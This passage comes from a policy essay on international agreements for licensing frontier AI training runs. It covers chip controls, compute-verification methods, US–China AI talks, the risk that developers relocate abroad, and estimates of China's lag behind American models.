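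Mutual recognition is the easiest of these designs to start because it needs only two governments. But it has no effect on a country that issues no licences and is willing to host unlicensed developers.

### An agency and a chip agreement

Nuclear energy provides another model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with national rules that grow stricter in stages. Developers would first notify the government about a frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval to start. Data centres would report how customers use their chips, and auditors would check the reports.

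An International AI Agency would then certify these national systems. It would be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a country without a certified system could not import advanced chips.

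Chip controls are optional in Trager and colleagues' plan, but they are the main reason to join Belfield's. Relying on chip controls makes enforcement simpler, because chips are physical objects with few possible makers. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the main group of nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. The argument depends on frontier training still needing huge numbers of advanced chips, and Belfield accepts that better algorithms or training across scattered sites would weaken it.

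The nuclear comparison has limits. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA verifies the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. Under an exact copy for AI, inspectors would check countries without frontier developers and exempt the United States and China. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, a process that Trager and colleagues consider too slow and political for AI. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb three years later.

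### Treaties with lower limits

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for AI treaties and found that most would start regulating at lower levels of compute than national laws do. The proposed thresholds ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A single H100 can perform 10^21 FLOP in a month, so a treaty with that threshold would have to regulate very many small users.

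Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty of their own, under which a network of government AI safety institutes would audit large models and could pause their development. They also quote a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current tests can't certify a system as safe. That limitation affects every design described here. Even if an international body certified a country's regulator as competent, the regulator might still be unable to tell whether a model is dangerous.

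A draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP, monitor runs from 10^22, and make owners register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This would end frontier training instead of licensing it, because the limit is very low by current standards. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, took 38 times the permitted compute, and a run at the limit costs only about $1.4 million at $2 per chip-hour.

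The cluster size at which registration begins makes sense given the ban. Sixteen H100s need 18 days to perform 10^22 FLOP but five years to perform 10^24, so nobody with an unregistered cluster could break the ban quickly. The treaty would give developers the strongest reason to go elsewhere, because no paperwork or safety testing would allow them to proceed.

| Design | Who has to join | What members or inspectors check | What happens to a country outside |
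|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | Countries with large markets, and preferably those that supply chips | Whether each national regulator meets the standard | It can't sell AI products to members, and may not get chips |
| Mutual recognition | Any two countries with similar licences | Whether the other country's licences are strict enough | Members don't accept its licences |
| Agency and chip agreement | Countries that make advanced chips or the equipment for them | National rules, data centres and eventually chips | It can't import advanced chips |
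| Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Every country that could host such a run, above all the United States and China | Runs from 10^22 FLOP and all but the smallest clusters | It could defeat the ban by hosting one large run |

### Checking what developers declare

All of these agreements need a way to verify that developers report their compute correctly. Erben and colleagues reviewed the methods available to the European Union, most of which would also suit an international body.

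The simplest check is to compare the developer's two calculations of training compute, one from the model's design and one from the hardware. The results can differ by a factor of two even when the developer is honest, and Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a violation. A developer that declared half its real compute might therefore go unnoticed.

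Officials could also check electricity use. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s uses about 49 gigawatt-hours before cooling. If the developer declared 5 × 10^25 FLOP, officials could ask why the run had used enough electricity for twice that much computation. But the developer could answer that its chips had run at only 20% utilisation. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing the developer's own figures can't expose fraud if the false figures are consistent with each other, and that direct verification requires access to the hardware.

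Cloud companies' records are more independent. However, they give only an upper limit on the size of a run, because a customer may have used the chips for other work. They are also less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. The EU also faces a legal obstacle, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could volunteer their providers' records as proof of compliance. An international agreement would remove much of this obstacle, because the country with the data centre could collect the records and share them.

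### Finding runs that nobody declared

A developer may also declare nothing. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors visited the sites it declared, but its secret nuclear sites became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then began to consider information from national intelligence services, according to Trager and colleagues. An AI agency that inspected only registered data centres could likewise miss secret ones.

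Erben and colleagues describe several ways to look for undeclared runs, at very different stages of readiness.

| Method | What it could find | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing compute estimates | Careless under-reporting | Usable now |
| Cloud companies' usage records | Under-reporting on rented chips | Technically feasible, but needs legal powers over foreign providers |
| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Developers that might be hiding a run | Banks already do this; the American rules for AI never took effect |
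| Maps of large clusters | Sites that could host an undeclared run | Feasible with public reports, chip sales records, satellite images and power data |
| Estimating compute from test scores | Large errors in either direction | Usable for rough spot checks, if officials can test the model |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Either kind of violation | EU law already provides it |
| Activity logs on the chips, with inspections | Either kind of violation | Only proposed; the technology isn't ready |

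Violations are easier to detect when the threshold is higher. To perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s drawing 20 megawatts, which would be hard to hide from the electricity company. Sixteen H100s draw only 11 kilowatts, about as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. The treaty Scher and colleagues propose would therefore depend heavily on tracking individual chips, including those already sold.

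Chip logs would help most between countries that don't trust each other, because inspectors could learn how much training was done without relying on the developer or its government. Erben and colleagues say this would require governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers around the world to work together. For now, an agreement would have to rely on records and maps, which are probably good enough to deter a commercial developer but are less reliable when a government is helping to hide the training run.

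### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House did not say when the channel would open or which incidents would justify using it, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

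On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, published that day, said the details of the incident channel were still to be settled.

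None of this limits training. At the same summit, Trump told other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", and said the United States would not allow it, The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. So the two governments disagree about whether an international regulator should exist.

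Talks between the US and China could still produce some of what a licensing agreement would need. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first have to make their main AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. That would give each government a reporting system and some experience of trusting the other's reports. Shared testing methods could also become the basis for a minimum standard.

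Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations is less hopeful. He told a panel that the September results may be nearly the most that the current relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up. Trager and colleagues argue that aviation and nuclear agreements were easier because the major powers had a common interest in safe flights and in keeping other countries from getting the bomb, while their interests in AI partly conflict.

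The clearest example is chips, which remained in dispute at the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said afterwards that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Belfield's agreement would offer chips to any country that regulated its developers properly. But the United States is withholding them from China because China is a rival, and has not said that better regulation would change this. China therefore has no prospect of getting more chips by licensing its developers. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

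### The reward for staying outside

The reward for staying outside a licensing agreement grows as more countries join. If almost every country with large data centres joined, any developer that couldn't get a licence would want to train in the few that hadn't, and those countries could charge high prices.

An import ban may not offset that reward. A small country that rents out data centres but has no AI companies of its own sells hardly any AI products, so it would lose little directly. Its tenants would lose customers in member countries, which would discourage a commercial developer but not one that wanted the model for its own use.

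Losing access to chips would hurt such a country much more. The Malaysian site described earlier could perform 10^27 FLOP in 50 days if one developer used all of it. If the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year and the site gets no new chips, the largest run would take it 200 days after one year and 800 days after two. The country would soon have nothing to offer a frontier developer. Most governments that want a data-centre industry would probably rather license training than accept this.

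But the old chips would still work, and better algorithms would let developers get more from them every year. So a chip ban can keep outsiders away from the frontier, but it can't permanently stop them from training a model with a particular dangerous ability.

A ban on chip exports also needs fewer members than a ban on imports of AI products. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations, so a club of suppliers might be easier to form than a UN treaty. Trager and colleagues think clubs are quicker to set up and their members are more willing to share secrets, but they expect countries outside a club to see its standards as less legitimate and to follow them less.

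China's position matters most in the longer run. Its chipmakers now have few advanced chips to spare for other countries. If they catch up, they could supply the countries that a club had excluded, and those countries would again find it attractive to host unlicensed runs. An agreement that included both the United States and China would prevent this. It would also cover about 82% of the AI compute supplied since 2022, according to Epoch AI's estimates, even if no other country joined.

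An agreement without the United States would not cover most of the world's AI chips, and European developers could still rent those chips. Member countries could threaten to ban American AI products until the United States joined, but their businesses depend on those products, and the countries would still have to buy chips from American companies.

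## Does the risk of relocation defeat the case for national licensing?

Opponents of a national licence argue that it could leave the world in more danger than having no licence. Careful companies would obey it and slow down, while reckless ones would train abroad, where the home government couldn't monitor them. Developers in countries with weaker rules would carry on as before. If those foreign developers took the lead, the government that introduced the licence would have little influence over the most dangerous models and no quick way to regain that influence.

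The argument covers both relocation, in which a company moves itself or its training runs, and displacement, in which nobody moves but foreign rivals gain because domestic companies have slowed down. Displacement needs its own evidence. American law can still apply to an American company that moves to Norway, but it can't require a license from a laboratory in Beijing that has no American chips, staff or customers. The studies of European cement and steel imports would have detected both effects, and they found neither to be significant. But those findings may not apply to AI, because a developer that gets ahead can use its model to help build the next one, whereas a steelmaker that wins an order gains only that order.

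### The comparison with offshore finance

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, argues that companies will evade AI rules the way rich people evade taxes. In his example, a holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm, runs it in a rented Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey, so no single country sees the whole business. He also expects American states to compete for AI companies, as Delaware does for company registrations and South Dakota for trusts. Shipowners chose their own regulators even though ships are huge and easy to track, so he thinks software will be even harder to control.

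The company in that example uses a model that somebody else trained to produce election misinformation, which takes little compute. Nussbaum accepted that the most effective models of 2023 were large, expensive and mostly owned by firms with a lot to lose, but he expected models to become smaller and spread to less cautious owners. His prediction is a stronger objection to rules on how people use AI than to a licence for very large training runs. Even if shell companies hide who owns a data centre, they can't hide the electricity that such a run uses.

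### How many runs would have to leave?

An illustrative calculation shows how much relocation a licence can withstand. Suppose ten training runs each carry one unit of risk, for a total of 10. A licence halves the risk of every run that stays, and k runs move to places where each carries m units. The total becomes

(10 − k) × 0.5 + k × m = 5 − 0.5k + mk.

The licence stops helping when the total is back at 10, which happens when

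k = 5 / (m − 0.5).

| Risk of each run abroad (m) | Total if one run leaves | Total if three leave | Departures that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 2 |

If a run is as dangerous abroad as it would have been at home without licensing, m is 1. Licensing then becomes useless only if all ten runs leave, and even then it does no harm. Relocation by itself can make the world more dangerous than it would be without licensing only if moving makes a run riskier, for example because the foreign site is easier to steal from or the developer becomes more secretive. A departing developer's existing recklessness doesn't count as added risk, because the developer would have been just as reckless at home without licensing.

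If moving abroad doubles a training run's risk, licensing stops reducing the overall risk once a third of the runs have moved. Nobody has measured m, the factor by which moving multiplies the risk. It would probably be well below 2 if the home country's law still applied to the company abroad, and higher if the company had cut its ties with the home country and moved somewhere with no scrutiny of training runs.

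If the licence is weak, fewer runs need to move abroad before the total risk exceeds its level without licensing. If the licence reduces the risk of each remaining run by only a fifth, the total starts at 8, and with m at 2 the second departure raises it above the original 10. Because there are few frontier companies, one company's departure can also move several runs at once. Suppose five developers make two runs each and m is 2. The first company to leave raises the total from 5 to 8, and the second raises it to 11.

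The formula leaves out displacement, in which foreign firms start or expand projects because licensed companies have slowed down. If those projects add three units of risk, the licence still reduces total risk when one run relocates at m = 2, but not when two do. Companies that stay might also rush to make up lost time, which would raise the risk of their runs above 0.5. On the other hand, a foreign government might copy the licence. If that halved the risk of four foreign runs, it would remove two units, more than the 1.5 that one relocated run adds when m is 2. The formula also treats risk as additive, although one very dangerous model could matter more than the other nine together.

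### How far behind are Chinese developers?

The risk of relocation depends mostly on China. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier development, according to The National Law Review, and no third country is close to either. The usual way to measure the gap between the two countries is to find an older American model about as capable as a new Chinese one and count the months between their release dates.

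CAISI, the federal testing body, estimated in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese company's June 2026 model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and level with a February 2026 Anthropic model on cyber tasks. An earlier CAISI evaluation (2026) placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, further behind. In Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries since 2023, which uses an index combining many tests, every frontier model was American. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November 2026, includes a more recent Epoch AI comparison.

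| Estimate | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026, cyber only | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best Chinese model at each date | 7, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3, compared with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 |

The gap looks much smaller on some other measures. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3% in October, down from 9% in May, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. On the test it cited, DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4.

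Percentages like these depend heavily on the choice of test. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91% and the best American model at 95% on a set of hard science questions that most leading models now answer. The scores were 42% and 80% for rewriting programs in another programming language, and 21% and 57% for turning known software flaws into working attacks. Months are also a better unit for this question, because the main burden of a licence on a developer is delay.

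Early headlines about Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, suggested a smaller gap between Chinese and American AI than later measurements did. When Moonshot released it in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the leading American models in one kind of coding test, which unsettled policymakers who had taken comfort in an American lead of six to 12 months. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), in which Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. By mid-September, Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth in a ranking of general ability, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology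 gap with US* (2026).

These estimates all compare released models. American companies also have unreleased ones, so their real lead may be longer, although Chinese companies may be holding models back too. Each month of lead also represents more progress than it used to. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind, a smaller gap than for earlier Chinese models, but he added that "the months are denser now".

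### What a delay would do to the lead

Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and must wait two months for permission before each run. If they can apply for the next licence during the current run, they may lose no time after the first wait. If each wait instead adds two months to a new model's development, their lead shrinks to one month after three generations, and the fourth wait puts them behind. The design of the procedure therefore matters as much as the length of the wait. A single delay of a year would use up the lead immediately.

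That calculation assumes that Chinese developers keep the same pace. Some of their progress probably comes from distillation, which here means extracting abilities from American models. The FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of this in September, according to The Korea Times. If American models came out later, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and their progress would slow too. Several of China's leading laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

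The government could also try to make up the lost time. Tom's Hardware expects the November limits on renting chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation to widen the gap to as much as nine months. It also cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has already postponed releases. In October, before the new limits, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence argued that the gap would shrink because Chinese companies were getting better at using the hardware they had. Neither forecast can be tested before the 2027 releases.

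A short gap between American and Chinese models limits the benefits of a licence as well as the burden it can reasonably impose. If an American regulator blocked a model because it could break into computer networks, a Chinese model with the same ability might appear four to eight months later, and its developer might publish the weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few American models had done before. Blocking the American model would give companies some valuable months to repair their software, but it could not delay the spread of the ability by years.

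### Is displacement already happening?

The nearest thing to a test is the June 2026 order that stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days later. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described Silicon Valley's excitement about it while Washington was still arguing about how to release Anthropic's models. According to The National Law Review, President Macron of France warned that an American off switch would hurt American AI companies too. The same publication reported that by the middle of the year, Chinese models handled about 61% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

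These reports show that foreign customers had alternatives, but not that the order made them switch. Customers may have chosen Chinese models because they are cheaper and can run on customers' own computers. The order didn't restrict training, so it could reduce Anthropic's sales but had little direct effect on what the company could build next. A training licence might instead delay new products while leaving existing ones on sale.

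Customers who do switch to Chinese models get weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tests that involved turning software flaws into attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. These results support the worry about weaker rules abroad. But criminals can download GLM-5.2 whether or not the United States licenses training, and the ordinary businesses that might switch because of licensing are not the people who would misuse Chinese models. The larger danger from their switching is that it would give Chinese developers more money to train stronger models.

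### When strict rules spread instead

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe states that use regulation to promote their own interests and companies that try to influence or capture the regulators. Both have to weigh regulatory arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, against fragmentation, in which companies face separate requirements in each country. They expect some countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, and others to act alone because the stakes are high. If they are right, American licensing rules might spread to Britain or Canada, but probably not to China.

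A strict rule sometimes spreads to other jurisdictions without any agreement between them. In 1970 Congress allowed California to set tougher limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. In 1990 Congress raised the national standard to California's level, and in 1994 twelve eastern states asked to adopt California's next standard. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California Effect, and the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar Brussels Effect for EU law. The effect is "de jure" when other governments copy the rule, and "de facto" when companies follow it everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two.

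Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, predicted both kinds of effect for parts of the EU's AI Act, which was then a proposal. In the same year Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, gave a California rule about training data, or one modelled on the AI Act, about an 80% chance of spreading de facto, but a rule based on training compute only about 20%. He argued that a rule that depended on where the training happened would not spread, because companies could easily train in another state. Google, for example, already had data centres in Nevada and none in California.

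Bradford's theory has five conditions, and they give different results for three kinds of AI rule.

| Condition | Licence tied to the place of training | Rule about a product's features | Condition of sale about how the model was trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market is too big to give up | No help, since the developer can train elsewhere and still sell there | Met by the US and the EU | Met by the US and the EU |
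| Officials can enforce the rule | At home only | Yes, by testing the product | Only with records from abroad |
| The rule is stricter than others | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Companies can't escape by moving | Not met | Met | Met |
| One version is cheaper than two | No help, since the one version can come from abroad | Often not met, because a company can change settings by country | Usually met, because a second large run is so expensive |

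Rules about training are more likely to meet the last condition than many rules about products. A company can cheaply add a warning label or a filter for one country. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that a change early in development forces a company to maintain two versions from then on, which they call "early forking". A second run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at the rental price used earlier, so a developer that had to change its training to sell in Europe would probably sell the same model everywhere.

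Josephson expected companies to fork late instead, offering Californians a weaker snapshot of the model taken before training crossed the threshold. This wouldn't work against a rule that covers every model from a company that has trained a large one. SB 53 is partly such a rule, because one large run is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Josephson's other main reason for the low estimate was that in 2022 he could find no serious public discussion of regulating model size. California and New York have since passed laws with compute thresholds, so his estimate of 20% now looks too low for a rule that applies to models entering the market.

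A safety practice spreads in this way, but the regulator's power to refuse a license does not. A foreign developer might test its models at intervals during training because American customers require proof, but no American official could stop the run. The developer could also give up the American market, as companies have temporarily done with some products in Europe, or keep the model for internal use.

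Governments have been slow to copy one another's AI rules. None of the other 19 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had copied the EU's legal duty to evaluate models, although the Californian and New York laws did reuse the figure of 10^26 operations from the 2023 federal order. Siegmann and Anderljung thought in 2022 that China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU, because China had borrowed from European law before. Chinese copying would help an American licence only if China also slowed its own frontier developers, and so gave up a chance to catch up.

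### How large a lead is enough?

Amodei wants some legal controls on training but accepts that the displacement argument limits how far they can go. In an essay quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants tighter export controls to lengthen the lead. His company would benefit commercially if Congress took this advice, because the controls would hold back some of its competitors.

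Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that "get ahead first" could become a permanent excuse for not regulating, because whenever American models are ahead, somebody will point to another Chinese advantage. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, so talk of scientists returning home is exaggerated. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its developers are short of chips, which more electricity doesn't solve.

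Qian is persuasive about the lack of a stopping point, but less persuasive in calling China "nowhere close" to catching up. The estimates above put China four to eight months behind, and a slow licensing authority could easily take that long to issue a licence. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, calls the gap "narrow and fragile" in The Korea Times. The lead has ranged from four to 14 months without any licensing, so it could also shrink for unrelated reasons, and people would probably still blame licensing.

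Industry has similarly used the threat to leave, as OpenAI did when it opposed SB 1047, although Senator Wiener and Redwood Research both doubt that a company could escape regulation by leaving. A company with an interest in avoiding a licence may still be right that the licence would drive it out, but legislators can reasonably ask which part of its work would move, where to, and how long a wait would make the move worthwhile. Without those answers, they can't tell whether to drop the licence, shorten the wait or extend the law to runs abroad.

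Congress could answer Qian's question by putting a number in the statute. For example, it could require the licensing authority to decide within 30 days, and allow more time only while CAISI estimated the American lead at six months or more. But CAISI's estimates for a single Chinese model differed by two months depending on whether it looked at overall ability or at cyber tasks, and developers would have good reason to argue for the smaller figure.
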